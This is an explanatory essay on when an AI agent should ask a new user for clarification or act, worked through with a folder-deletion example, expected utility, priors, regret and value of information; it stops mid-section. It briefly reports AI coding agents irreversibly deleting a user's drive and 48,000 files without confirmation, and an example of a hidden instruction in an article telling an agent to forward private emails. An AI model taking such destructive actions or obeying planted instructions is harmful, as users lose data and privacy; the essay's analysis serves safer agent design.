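# Ask or Act: How an Agent Should Treat a User It Knows Nothing About

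## The decision an agent faces with a new user

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on a person's behalf, such as running commands, moving files, sending messages and buying things. People instruct it in ordinary language, which leaves a lot out. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a flight to London" without mentioning a budget, departure time or views on layovers. They argue that a more capable model would not close these gaps, because only the user can supply the missing information. A long-serving human assistant would remember the user's preferences, but an agent that has never dealt with the user has to guess, ask, or choose something that suits most people well enough.

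Choosing between asking and acting is a problem in decision theory, the study of how to make choices with uncertain results. Designers of interactive software have long known about this problem. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) names the computer scientist Eric Horvitz as a forerunner. Two of his design principles concern uncertainty about a user's goals and the use of dialogue to resolve it, despite the drawbacks of asking.

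A small case contains most of the difficulty. A stranger opens a conversation with an agent and writes: "clear out this folder". Some people who write this want the files gone; call such a person a remover. Others want the files out of the way but kept, and such a person is a keeper. Both send the same words. The agent can delete the files for good, or it can archive them, that is, move them to storage from which the user can fetch them back. Suppose that nine in ten users who send this message are removers, and that the results have these values:

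| | Remover (9 in 10) | Keeper (1 in 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the files | 10 | −100 |
| Archive the files | 6 | 8 |

Leaving the folder untouched has a value of 0, and the other values measure gain or loss relative to that. Asking the user first subtracts 2, whoever the user is. Deletion is disastrous for a keeper. A remover values archiving less than deletion because archived files still take up space and somebody will have to delete them later.

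The case is plausible. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, illustrates a misunderstood task with a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files.

### Right nine times in ten, and still a bad bet

A *user type* is everything about a user's wishes that bears on which act is best. The agent does not know it at the start. In the folder case it has two possible values, remover and keeper; whether the user also likes short replies is no part of it, since neither act depends on that. Other authors call much the same thing a latent goal, an intent or a hidden state. The *prior* is the set of probabilities that the agent gives to the types before this user has revealed anything, here 0.9 and 0.1. (Where an agent could get such figures for a complete stranger is a hard question in itself.)

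The agent's *belief* is its current set of probabilities, which starts as the prior and changes with what the user says and does. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual update rule, Bayes's rule, which multiplies the probability of each type by the chance that a user of that type would have said this, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the stranger adds "I need the space", and half of all removers would say this but only one in ten keepers would. The products are 0.45 and 0.01, so the belief that this is a remover rises from 0.9 to about 0.98.

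To compare acts the agent needs their *expected utility*: the value of each possible result, weighted by its probability and added up. Before the stranger has added anything, the sums are

- delete: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1
- archive: 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 8 = 6.2

Deleting is right for nine users in ten, but on average it is worse than ignoring the request. If the agent deletes for a hundred such users, the ninety removers gain a total of 900 and the ten keepers lose 1,000. Archiving for all hundred yields 620. An agent that treats the most likely reading of a message as certain will delete, and its record will look good as long as nobody measures how large its failures are.

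The choice depends on the size of the utilities as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with an umbrella and a 60 per cent chance of rain. If being dry but encumbered is worth 5, wet 0, and dry and free 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 4. If the values are 4, 2 and 8, which rank the outcomes in the same order, leaving it at home is better, by 4.4 to 4. The same is true of the folder. If a keeper's loss were 20 instead of 100, deletion would have an expected utility of 7 and would beat archiving, even though it would still be a keeper's worst outcome in the table.

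Multiplying every value by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the decision, so the points need no natural unit. But they must put different kinds of loss, such as lost photographs and the ten seconds it takes to read a question, on a common scale. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), who model when people ask for clarification in *Act or Clarify?*, see no obvious way to do this, since an overlong answer wastes time while breaking down the wrong door may be irreversible. The values in the folder table presuppose a solution. In practice, the decision depends mostly on the −100, which is also the value a new agent is least able to estimate, since the folder might hold old screenshots or the only copy of a thesis.

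*Regret* is the gap between what the agent achieved and the best it could have achieved had it known the user's type. An agent that archives a remover's files gets 6 where 10 was possible, a regret of 4. One that deletes a keeper's files gets −100 where 8 was possible, a regret of 108. The other two entries carry no regret, because deleting is best for a remover and archiving is best for a keeper. The agent has a reason to find out more because neither act is best for both types.

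A *clarifying question* is a message meant to learn the user's type before acting, at some cost to the user. *CLEAT* (2026), a paper on training agents to ask, stresses that its purpose is to inform the decision about the task, and that asking is not a goal in itself. Much of what passes for checking therefore doesn't qualify. "Shall I delete the files, or store them somewhere else?" separates removers from keepers. "Are you sure you want to clear out this folder?" does not, because both will say yes, so the user bears a cost of 2 and the agent learns nothing about their type. The cost covers the effort of reading the question and writing an answer, both of which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also count. Whether a good question is worth its cost depends on the figures in the table and takes a further calculation.

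Dong and colleagues say the choice between asking and acting should depend on how ambiguous the request is, how bad a wrong act would be, and how much effort a question demands of the user. In the folder case, these are the nine-to-one split, the −100 and the 2. A rule based on only one of them, such as "ask whenever confidence is below 95 per cent", would treat a folder of screenshots the same way as a thesis.

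### The agent's options

Savage's (1972) *Foundations of Statistics* uses the example of making an omelet to introduce acts and their consequences. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth, which may be rotten, lies beside it. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl and risk the other five, break it into a saucer first and have a saucer to wash, or throw it away and perhaps waste a good egg.

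Deleting the folder is like breaking the egg into the bowl. Doing nothing, which includes refusing, is like throwing the egg away. It avoids disaster, but nine users in ten go without something they could safely have had. Breaking the egg into the saucer both limits the damage and shows whether the egg is good. With the folder, these take separate actions. Archiving limits the damage but doesn't by itself reveal the user's type, while asking a question reveals the type but leaves the folder as it is until the user answers.

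Archiving is the milder act, which no type of user finds terrible and at least one finds second best. Many requests allow an act like this. Tsvilodub and colleagues describe a bartender whose customer asks what drinks there are. The bartender can guess and list only the soft drinks, ask what the customer wants, or list everything, which is tedious but serves any customer. Their payoff table has the same structure as the one for the folder, with listing every drink in place of archiving.

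The agent can also act and then invite a *correction*, which is a user's reply saying what to change about an act already taken. For example, it archives the files and writes, "I have moved these to the archive; tell me if you want them deleted for good." A user who wants to keep the files need not answer, and one who wants them deleted can get that with one short message. The same invitation is useless after a deletion, because there is nothing left to change. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues observe that earlier work on clarification generally ended the conversation once the assistant had acted, which leaves out this option. In their model, the user may reply to an act or close the conversation. Savage would have counted the whole plan, archiving now and deleting later if told to, as a single act, like his example "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast".

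Real instructions to models mix these options. OpenAI imagines a user who asks an assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The reply it approves offers to archive the emails, promises a list of newsletters before any unsubscribing, and asks whether that sounds good. This is a milder act and a question together, and it is striking that the user had used the word "deleting". Elsewhere the same document tells models to assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person wants, and to avoid trivial questions. It also tells them to minimise the expected irreversible costs of a misunderstanding. With the folder these two instructions pull apart: the average user is a remover, and the irreversible cost falls on the keeper. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the general aim as filling in details autonomously while controlling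 side effects in the world, and leaves the rate of exchange between the two to judgement. (The company has since revised the document; the August 2026 changes in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mostly concern other matters, such as conversations with teenagers.)

Considering only two types of user and a handful of acts simplifies the problem. A real user might want to delete only the duplicates, or everything except one subfolder. Savage called such a reduced problem a small world, and admitted that he could give no general criteria for choosing one well. The choice matters for an agent too, because if its list of possible types omits "keeper", its calculations can't account for the harm of deleting a keeper's files.

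### What is different about a first meeting

The calculations above would also apply to a user the agent had known for ten years, but with better probabilities. With a new user, the agent faces a *cold start*, the period in which a system must serve someone for whom it has no history. In one experiment by Dong and colleagues, an agent saw five earlier rounds of a traveller's flight choices before it had to predict the next one, whereas the agent helping the stranger with the folder has only four words to go on.

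The agent and a new user also have no shared habits. Two people who have worked together for a year know what they mean by "clear out". The agent and the user do not know each other, so a user who wants to keep the files may still write "clear out", assuming that the program will move them to a bin before destroying them.

The agent also doesn't know how much its questions and mistakes will bother the user. The figure of 2 is at best an average. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* treats the amount of interaction users will tolerate as a limit on how much an agent can recover of what they left unsaid. Some users take a question as a sign of care and others as a sign of incompetence, and the agent may only find out which by asking one. The same is true of mistakes, since some users will shrug off a wrongly archived folder and others will never let the agent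 handle a folder again.

Finally, the table covers one request, but a new user may have hundreds more. *Abandonment*, a dissatisfied user leaving for good, ends the benefit to the user and the agent's chance to learn. Caution is not always the best response, because a needless question can also drive a user away, and what the agent learns on the first day can help with every later request. Early questions also affect how users answer later ones. OpenAI warns that too many confirmations for trivial actions could lead users to approve everything automatically, in which case the agent can no longer learn from their answers.

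### Wishes, facts and trust

In late 2025, Google's coding tool Antigravity wiped a user's entire D: drive. According to TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized*, the user had asked the agent to clear a project's cache, but it ran a command on the whole drive without asking for confirmation. The OECD's incident record, *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025), describes the user as a photographer from Greece, not a developer, and the loss as irreversible.

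The agent made a different kind of mistake here than in the folder case, though the two look alike. It correctly understood that the user wanted files deleted, but it deleted them in the wrong place, so a better estimate of what people mean by "clear" would not have saved the drive. The same is true of the case reported in SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. A junction is a link that makes a folder stored in one place appear inside another, so a deletion that follows it can reach files far outside the folder the user meant.

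Formally, doubt about facts fits into the same table. Savage split his two states into four to cover a cook who does not know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet. An agent unsure whether a backup exists can do the same, since the user may be a remover or a keeper, and either may or may not have a backup. Separating doubt about wishes from doubt about facts is still useful in practice, because the missing information is in different places and the remedies therefore differ.

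Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, build an agent around this difference. It generates several readings of what the user wants and, for each, the probabilities of its next action. Total uncertainty about that action, measured as entropy (how widely the probabilities are spread), splits exactly into two parts. One is disagreement between the readings, which only the user can settle. The other is the average uncertainty within each reading, which the agent should settle by looking. Suppose nine in ten readings of the folder request make deletion certain and the tenth makes archiving certain. The entropy is then about 0.47 bits, all from disagreement about what the user wants. If the agent also cannot tell which of two equally likely folders "this" means, each reading has one more bit of uncertainty, which a look at the user's screen may remove. When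 disagreement is high, the agent asks the user before checking anything, because the facts it needs to check can depend on the goal. However, the measure ignores stakes, so the 0.47 bits would be the same if a keeper lost 1 point instead of 100.

Agents may well lack facts about the world more often than information only the user has. Li and colleagues sorted 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers of shops and airlines, and found that 89.1 per cent concerned information about the world and 10.9 per cent information that only the user had. The ratio comes from customer service, where most of what an agent needs is in a database, and it covers every step of a conversation, not only the opening. It is still a useful warning against asking people for what a program could look up. In one of the paper's examples of failure, an agent asks a traveller for a ticket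 number it could have retrieved with its own tools.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) takes a simpler approach. It prompts the model to score its uncertainty about the request separately from its confidence in the action, and to consider whether a real user would be content with any valid option or probably has a specific one in mind. A user who asks for the folder to be emptied probably has a specific option in mind, because deleting and archiving the files would both empty it, but someone who wants to keep them would be content only with archiving.

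Doubt about whether the user can be trusted is a different problem. The user may have no right to the files, or may be destroying evidence. Clarifying questions work because the user and the agent want the same outcome, which gives the user reason to answer truthfully. Someone who wants to destroy a colleague's work will give whatever answer gets it deleted. The table also leaves out the person who is harmed, because it covers only the user's gains and losses. OpenAI therefore lists harmful instructions as a separate risk from misread goals and errors of execution, and addresses it with rules about which requests a model must refuse. A question can still help when an honest user passes on someone else's words. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in an article containing a hidden instruction to forward private emails. If the agent asks, the user will say they don't want the emails forwarded.

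Even when the user is honest and the agent has checked the facts, an agent told to "clear out this folder" still does not know whether the user wants the files deleted or kept. It cannot find this out with its tools, and the user, who is the only person who knows, may not want to be asked.

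## What it means to know nothing about a user

The calculations so far have given the agent a prior of 0.9, even though the user who wants a folder cleared out is a stranger. Whether the agent may use such a figure depends on what "knowing nothing" means. It may have no probabilities for removers and keepers at all. It may see no reason to favour either type, and so give each a probability of one half. Or it may know a good deal about thousands of earlier users and lack only a history of this one. The best first move depends on which case applies.

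To compare asking with the other moves, we need its utility for each type of user. Suppose the user answers truthfully and the agent then does what they want. A remover gets 10 for the deletion minus 2 for the question, which is 8, and a keeper gets 8 minus 2, which is 6. With the prior of 0.9 that the user is a remover, asking has an expected utility of 7.8, compared with 6.2 for archiving and −1 for deleting.

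### One half or one third

An old way to handle ignorance is to give every alternative the same probability when there is no known reason to expect one over another. John Maynard Keynes named this the *principle of indifference*, though he was critical of it. Its defenders, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, hold that any unequal assignment would amount to claiming knowledge. Its critics object that the principle derives information from ignorance.

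With two user types, the agent assigns removers a probability of 1/2. Archiving and asking then tie with an expected utility of 7, while deleting has −45. But there are two kinds of keepers: those who want the files archived here and those who want them archived elsewhere. The agent has no reason to think any of the three resulting types more likely than the others, so it assigns removers 1/3. Archiving (7.3) now beats asking (6.7), although the agent has learned nothing about the user. If it instead splits removers into those who want the folder itself gone and those who want only its contents gone, their combined probability rises to 2/3 and asking beats archiving by the same margin.

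Philosophers call a list of alternatives like this a partition, and the objection is that the principle's answer depends on which partition is used. *Ignorance and Indifference* (Norton, 2008) repeats Keynes's example of a man who may come from France, Ireland or Great Britain. The probability that he comes from France is 1/3, but it becomes 1/2 if Ireland and Great Britain are merged into "the British Isles". *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) describes an investor who assigns equal probabilities and changes her investment on learning that there is no life on Mars, which has no bearing on her returns. The problem is even clearer with yes-or-no alternatives. *HPS 0628 Paradox*, a University of Pittsburgh teaching text, assigns 1/2 to each alternative in "red or not", "black or not" and "blue or not", which gives the three colours a total probability of 3/2.

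Quantities cause the same difficulty. Suppose the agent knows only that this user needs between 10 and 60 seconds to answer a question. If it spreads its belief evenly over those times, the probability that the user needs more than 20 seconds is 0.8. The same range can also be expressed as one to six questions a minute. If the agent spreads its belief evenly over those rates instead, the probability of the same event, now described as fewer than three questions a minute, is 0.4.

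One reply is to find a privileged partition of the alternatives. The definition of a user type suggests one, since it counts only differences that affect which act is best. If the agent has a single archive, the distinction between "here" and "elsewhere" doesn't count. Norton cites similar advice from the statisticians Kass and Wasserman, who would use scientific judgement to choose a level of detail that is meaningful for the problem. This is sensible in practice, but oddly, giving the agent a second storage disk would make the location matter and lower the probability that a stranger wants the files destroyed from 1/2 to 1/3. Dividing the alternatives as finely as possible doesn't obviously help either, because wishes about a folder have no smallest unit.

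The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to save the principle of indifference by adding a consistency requirement. People with the same knowledge should assign the same probabilities, so a prior must stay the same under any redescription that leaves the problem unchanged. For some problems, exactly one prior meets this requirement. Norton objects that the less one knows, the more redescriptions the prior has to stay the same under, until no prior can meet the requirement. Jaynes admitted in 1973 that this happens in a well-known puzzle about mixing wine and water, and Norton points out that the admission is missing from Jaynes's 2003 book. Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, identifies only two strategies for rescuing the principle from problems with continuous quantities. Jaynes's strategy is to show that the problem has a single right answer. The other is to show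 that it combines several different problems, and Shackel argues that the leading attempt at this, by Marinoff, fails.

The principle works when the set-up fixes the alternatives, as when a prize lies behind one of three doors, but nothing fixes them that way for a stranger's wishes. Norton concludes that probabilities can't represent complete ignorance. In his account, every open possibility gets the same degree of belief, and so does every combination of possibilities short of certainty. For example, "archived here" and "archived somewhere" would get the same degree. This is consistent, but an agent can't multiply such a degree by a payoff of 10 or −100, so it needs another way to choose.

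### Choosing without probabilities

Two well-known rules need only the values in the table and a complete list of types. *Maximin* selects the act whose worst result is best. *Minimax regret* selects the act whose largest regret is smallest.

| | Remover | Keeper | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | −100 | −100 | 108 |
| Archive | 6 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Ask, then act | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
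| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Under maximin, archiving and asking tie at 6, and their second-worst results also tie, at 8. The central objection to the rule is that it takes into account only the state with the lowest payoffs, however low these are (Puppe and Schlag, 2006). In the folder case, it ignores how much removers stand to gain. If deletion were worth 1,000 to a remover, asking would yield 998 or 6 and archiving 6 or 8, but they would still tie under maximin. Savage called the rule "ultrapessimistic", according to *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019).

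It also makes no use of hints. When the stranger adds "I need the space", no entry in the table changes, so neither maximin nor minimax regret gives a new answer. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains the statistician Abraham Wald's remedy, which is to judge whole policies in advance by their average results over everything the agent might observe. Half of removers and one keeper in ten would mention space. If the agent asks those who mention it and archives for the rest, removers get an average of 7 and keepers 7.8. The policy's worst figure is therefore 7, compared with 6 for either act alone.

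Minimax regret favours asking, because a truthful answer limits the regret to the value lost by asking, whoever the user turns out to be. The standard objection is that the rule violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the requirement that an option nobody would choose should not affect the choice among the others. Suppose the user is offline, so the agent can't ask, but it can also move the files to a bin that empties itself after thirty days. Using the bin is worth 8 to a remover and 5 to a keeper. When permanent deletion is available, the largest regret is 4 for archiving and 3 for the bin, so the agent uses the bin. If its designers take away permanent deletion, the best a remover could have had falls from 10 to 8. The largest regret is then 2 for archiving and still 3 for the bin, so the agent archives, even though it would not have chosen permanent deletion when that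 was available.

Theorists disagree about how damaging this is. *Econometrics For Decision Making* traces the objection to Chernoff in 1954 and reports two replies. Amartya Sen held that obeying such axioms is not a sound test of a decision rule, and Charles Manski argued that independence is not a virtue in itself. When minimax regret singles out one act, no other act is at least as good for every type and better for some. Other theorists have looked for axioms that the rule does satisfy. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) describes a set of eight, due to Stoye, that only minimax regret satisfies in full, and *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) keeps independence for a restricted class of acts. The folder example still suggests a practical worry. An agent's list of tools changes often, and its treatment of strangers would change with it for no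 reason a user could see.

*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* cites a result by Arrow and Hurwicz that conflicts with both minimax regret and equal probabilities. Under a few axioms of consistent choice and some technical conditions, a choice made in complete ignorance can depend only on the best and worst result of each act. Archiving and asking both have a best result of 8 and a worst of 6, so an agent that accepts the axioms must be indifferent between them, however optimistic it is. It would delete only if it gave the best result more than about 98 per cent of the weight. Such an agent lacks the ordinary reason for asking here, which is that most people who send this message want the files deleted and would be worse off if the agent archived them instead of asking.

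Some philosophers prefer to represent ignorance by a range of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares a coin that has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses with a coin that nobody has ever tossed. A single probability of 1/2 would describe both coins, but ranges can distinguish them by giving the first exactly 1/2 and the second the full range from 0 to 1. The full range has a serious drawback, known as belief inertia. Hearing "I need the space" multiplies the odds that the user is a remover by five. This changes a range from 0.1 to 0.9 into one from 0.36 to 0.98, but leaves a range from 0 to 1 as it was. An agent that started with the full range could therefore never learn anything from such remarks. Peter Walley, a leading theorist of such ranges, accepted this consequence and noted that ranges slightly short of the full one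 do allow learning.

### A draw from earlier users

An agent's operator usually knows more than that, because other people have sent similar requests before. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, supplied the theory for treating a stranger as one of many. In the games he studied, players don't know each other's payoffs, so each must form beliefs about the other's payoffs, then about the other's beliefs, and so on without end. Harsanyi stopped the regress by assuming that chance draws each player from a population of different "types" in proportions everyone knows. Players know their own type, but for the others they know only these proportions.

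In the folder example, chance draws the user from a population in which nine in ten want the files removed. The user knows what they want, but the agent knows only that proportion. A player's type, in Harsanyi's sense, includes their wishes and their information, such as whether the user thinks "clear out" will move the files to a bin. Harsanyi's populations were hypothetical, whereas a company with a million past conversations has a real one. But he allowed personal probabilities to be read as estimates of long-run frequencies, and a prior based on past users is such an estimate.

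The operator still has to decide which past users count as similar. Suppose that of a thousand people who sent the folder message, 800 used a programmers' tool and 200 a photo app, and that 792 of the tool's users and 108 of the app's were removers. That is still nine in ten overall, but splitting by channel gives 99 per cent removers in the tool and 54 per cent in the app. Deleting is then best in the tool on the table's values (8.9, against 8.0 for asking), while in the photo app asking is slightly better than archiving and deleting is far worse than both. This resembles the partition problem, except that the operator can check a grouping against the records, whereas no comparable check can show that 1/2 was a better guess than 1/3. Even a well-checked average will suit users with minority tastes badly.

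### What the folder already shows

The agent can also look at the folder, which requires nothing from the user. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) argues that a place where people have been acting already reflects what they want. In the paper's main example, Alice sends a household robot to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in its path. Alice has been walking around the room without breaking the vase, so the robot can infer that she cares about keeping it intact.

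Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, starts from a guess at Alice's wishes, expressed as weights on features such as the number of broken vases. It assumes that she acted on those wishes for a certain number of steps, nearly always choosing well when much was at stake and almost at random when little was. It then adds up the probabilities of all the histories that would have left the room as the robot finds it:

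p(room | weights) = Σ p(history | weights), summed over every history that ends in this room.

The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the observed room as probable as possible, allowing for a prior on the weights. The robot adds the adjusted weights to those for its instructed task and plans using the sum.

Shah and colleagues tested the simulated-past method in small grid worlds against three others. One followed the instruction literally, another penalised any change in the features, and the third penalised acts that made some states of the world unreachable. The robot left the vase intact under every method except the literal one. When the room also held a toy train running round a track, the robot that was penalised for any change broke the train at once to stop its position from changing. In another test, the robot had no instruction, and a basket holding two apples stood near some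 trees. Only the robot using the simulated-past method picked apples.

The algorithm failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The vase being intact was then no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked through it, while the two penalty-based methods avoided it. The algorithm did better when it wasn't told where Alice had started, because it then considered histories in which she might have broken the vase, and it avoided the vase. The results also depend on how long the algorithm assumes Alice was active. If the assumed time is too short, it can infer little from the room. If it is too long, the algorithm still learns what to avoid but underestimates how much Alice wants her tasks done, since collecting only two apples in a hundred steps suggests that she cares little about apples.

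The state of a user's files, like the state of a vase, can be evidence of what the user wants. Suppose that half of keepers have carefully sorted folders but only one remover in twenty does. If the agent finds dated subfolders and consistent file names, its belief that the user is a remover falls from 0.9 to about 0.47, and archiving becomes slightly better than asking. A heap of old downloads is weaker evidence, like the distant vase, since the files may have survived only because nobody ever looked at them.

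The original algorithm relied on hand-picked features and a complete model of how the world works. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced these with learned models and reproduced a specific skill of a simulated robot from a single observed state. The inferred wishes mostly favour leaving things as they are, so they still conflict with an instruction to change something. Shah and colleagues add the two with an adjustable weight, and suggest that the robot might do better to tell Alice about the conflict and ask. The conflict is acute in the folder case, because the folder's contents are evidence of what the owner wanted only before they wrote "clear out".

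### The same confidence from different evidence

Suppose the agent is 90 per cent confident that each of two users wants deletion. One has made twenty such requests before, and eighteen were for deletion. The other is a stranger from a population in which nine users in ten always want deletion and the tenth never does. For a single request, each act has the same expected utility with either user, so the best act in the table is the same for both.

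New evidence can change the two beliefs by very different amounts. If the familiar user says "no, keep those", the record becomes 18 in 21, or 0.86, but if the stranger says it, the probability that they are a remover drops from 0.9 to zero. The *Imprecise Probabilities* entry calls a belief's resistance to change its resiliency, and points out that resiliency alone cannot justify preferring to bet on the better-supported belief.

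*Vision* (An, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on home assistants, nevertheless argues that how much initiative an assistant should take depends on where its confidence comes from, not only on how high it is. An assistant that has repeatedly seen how a user likes the lights in a given situation might adjust them without asking. If its confidence comes mainly from other people's habits, it should suggest the change or ask. The best question also depends on how well the assistant knows the user. It might ask a stranger whether they usually want the blinds closed when the afternoon sun reaches the desk, and a familiar user whether they are working on the screen right now. When someone's choices simply vary, the paper recommends that the assistant stop looking for a fixed preference and choose something reversible, or ask only when the consequences are substantial.

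An and colleagues report no experiment, but their advice about questions follows from the arithmetic. A general question can permanently settle a stranger's type, but it would tell the agent little about a familiar user whose wishes vary. The case for acting more freely on personal history is weaker, and they make it only for reversible or low-risk acts. The familiar user wanted the files kept on two occasions out of twenty, and deleting them then loses 100 points however well the agent knows the user.

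Population figures may also be wrong for the users an agent meets, for instance because they come from last year's customers. The error matters only if it changes what the agent does. Suppose nine in ten users are removers. An agent with a prior of 0.7 asks, as it would with the right figure, and loses nothing. With a prior of 1/3, it archives and gets 6.2 on average, where asking would have given 7.8. With a prior of 0.99, it deletes and gets −1 on average, which is 8.8 less than asking would have given. In this example, the overestimate loses more than five times as much as the underestimate that leads the agent to archive.

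A prior of exactly zero for keepers is even worse because no later evidence can raise it, as Norton notes of zero priors in general. An agent with this prior would still treat the user as a remover after reading "please don't delete anything".

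## How sure to be before acting, and what a question is worth

When the agent is 90 per cent sure that the stranger is a remover, archiving the folder is a better bet than deleting it, but at 99 per cent deleting is better. The probability at which the two acts are equally good depends only on their utilities. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives such thresholds for software that offers help before anyone asks for it.

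He takes one action and one goal, which the user may or may not have. That leaves four outcomes, each with its own utility: the system acts or holds back, and the user has the goal or doesn't. If p is the probability that the user has the goal, the expected utilities are

- act: p × u(act, goal) + (1 − p) × u(act, no goal)
- hold back: p × u(hold back, goal) + (1 − p) × u(hold back, no goal)

Plotted against p, each of these is a straight line. Acting is worse at p = 0, when the user certainly lacks the goal, and better at p = 1, so the lines cross once, at the threshold.

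Let C be the loss from acting wrongly, which is u(hold back, no goal) − u(act, no goal). Let B be the loss from wrongly holding back, which is u(act, goal) − u(hold back, goal). A switch from holding back to acting gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. Acting is therefore better when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

p > C / (C + B)

*An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013), a paper on diagnosis from a 1991 conference, gives the threshold in this form.

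In the folder case, acting means deleting and holding back means archiving. C is the regret of deleting a keeper's files, 108, and B is the regret of archiving a remover's files, 4. The threshold is 108/112, or about 0.964, and the prior of 0.9 is below it.

The same result is easier to use as odds. The agent should prefer deletion to archiving when the odds that the user is a remover exceed C to B, here 27 to 1. The odds start at 9 to 1, so a remark three times as likely to come from a remover as from a keeper would raise them to 27 to 1. "I need the space" is five times as likely to come from a remover, so it raises the odds to 45 to 1, and the agent should then prefer deletion.

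The threshold also depends on what the agent can do instead of deleting. If it could not archive the folder and could only leave it alone, C would be 100 and B would be 10, which gives a threshold of 0.909. Being able to archive makes the agent more reluctant to delete, because a user who wants the folder gone loses less if the agent archives it than if the agent leaves it alone.

Horvitz points out that the threshold depends on circumstances. Unwanted help does more harm when the user is deep in other work, so C grows and the system should be surer before it acts. The system can act when it is less sure if the screen is large, because an unwanted window covers less of it, or if the user is in a hurry, because going without help does more harm.

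### Dialogue as a third option

Horvitz then adds a third option, asking the user, with one utility for users who have the goal and another for users who don't. This puts a third line on the graph. Asking usually does less harm than acting when the user doesn't have the goal, and is usually a little worse than acting when the user does, so the line for asking is flatter than the line for acting. The system should ask wherever the line for asking is the highest of the three. There are now two thresholds. The system does nothing below the lower one, asks between them, and acts above the upper one.

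LookOut, a system from Horvitz's group at Microsoft Research, put this into practice in the email and calendar program Outlook. Whenever the user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or make an appointment. The developers trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Every new user started with this model, and the system then refined it by recording which messages led that user to the calendar.

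Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted an appointment, or opened the calendar and filled in a draft for the user to correct. In one mode, an animated character asked the question aloud, then made an apologetic gesture and vanished if nobody answered. When the program couldn't identify a day and time in the message, it displayed a whole week instead of guessing, which is a milder act, like archiving.

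Users could set either the utilities or the two thresholds themselves. As Horvitz notes, thresholds chosen directly still imply utilities. A designer who lets an agent delete files at a confidence of 0.8 has in effect decided that deleting files a user wanted to keep is only four times as bad as archiving files a user wanted deleted, though few designers would agree with that if asked directly.

Horvitz collected data from several users on how long they liked to read a message before LookOut offered help, but he reports no comparison of people working with and without it. LookOut's mistakes also did little harm, since users could close an unwanted calendar window. An agent deciding whether to delete files could use the same calculation, but it would need different thresholds.

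*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends the graph to any number of acts. Each act has its own line, and the best achievable utility at each probability is the height of the highest line there. Some acts are never best, such as leaving the folder alone, which is worse than archiving for both types. The paper also drops the assumption that acts are ordered by increasing autonomy, with asking somewhere between doing nothing and acting. That order would mislead in the folder case, because archiving is the act below the lower threshold, and it changes the user's files while asking does not.

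### What the best possible answer is worth

Horvitz's designer has to supply the two utilities of dialogue. An agent can calculate them if it knows what answers a question may get and what it would do after each. The *value of information* is the expected gain from acting after an answer instead of before it, leaving out the cost of asking:

value of a question = (the sum, over all answers, of the answer's probability × the best expected utility after it) − the best expected utility now

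The agent should ask a question if its value exceeds the burden of asking it. If several questions qualify, the agent should choose the one with the largest difference between the two. Dong and colleagues, whose agents follow this rule, credit the idea to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966). *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) lists other uses of it in systems that ask for clarification, and notes that theories of this kind all predict that a question's value depends on its timing. In the folder case, for example, no answer can change anything once the files have been deleted.

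In the simplest case, a question reveals the user's type with certainty, and its value is the *expected value of perfect information*. At the prior of 0.9, the agent would archive if it could not ask. If the user is a remover, the agent deletes after asking and gets 10 instead of 6, a gain of 4. If the user is a keeper, the agent archives, as it would have anyway, and gains nothing. The expected gain is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) recommends the same procedure for deciding which uncertain input of an engineering model to study. For each possible finding, the analyst compares the best act given that finding with the act chosen beforehand, then averages the differences.

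The whole 3.6 comes from removers, because archiving already protects the keepers. Asking adds the chance to give the removers, who are nine users in ten, what they wanted.

Let q be the share of removers. As long as archiving is the best act without an answer, perfect information is worth 4q. Above the threshold of 0.964, the agent would delete without an answer. An answer then helps only the keepers, saving each from a loss of 108, so it is worth 108(1 − q). The value peaks at the threshold, where both expressions equal about 3.86. The two expressions are also the expected regrets of archiving and deleting, respectively. As Tsvilodub and colleagues note, the expected regret of the act an agent would choose now equals the expected value of perfect information.

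Subtracting the cost of the question gives the two thresholds, which look like this for different costs:

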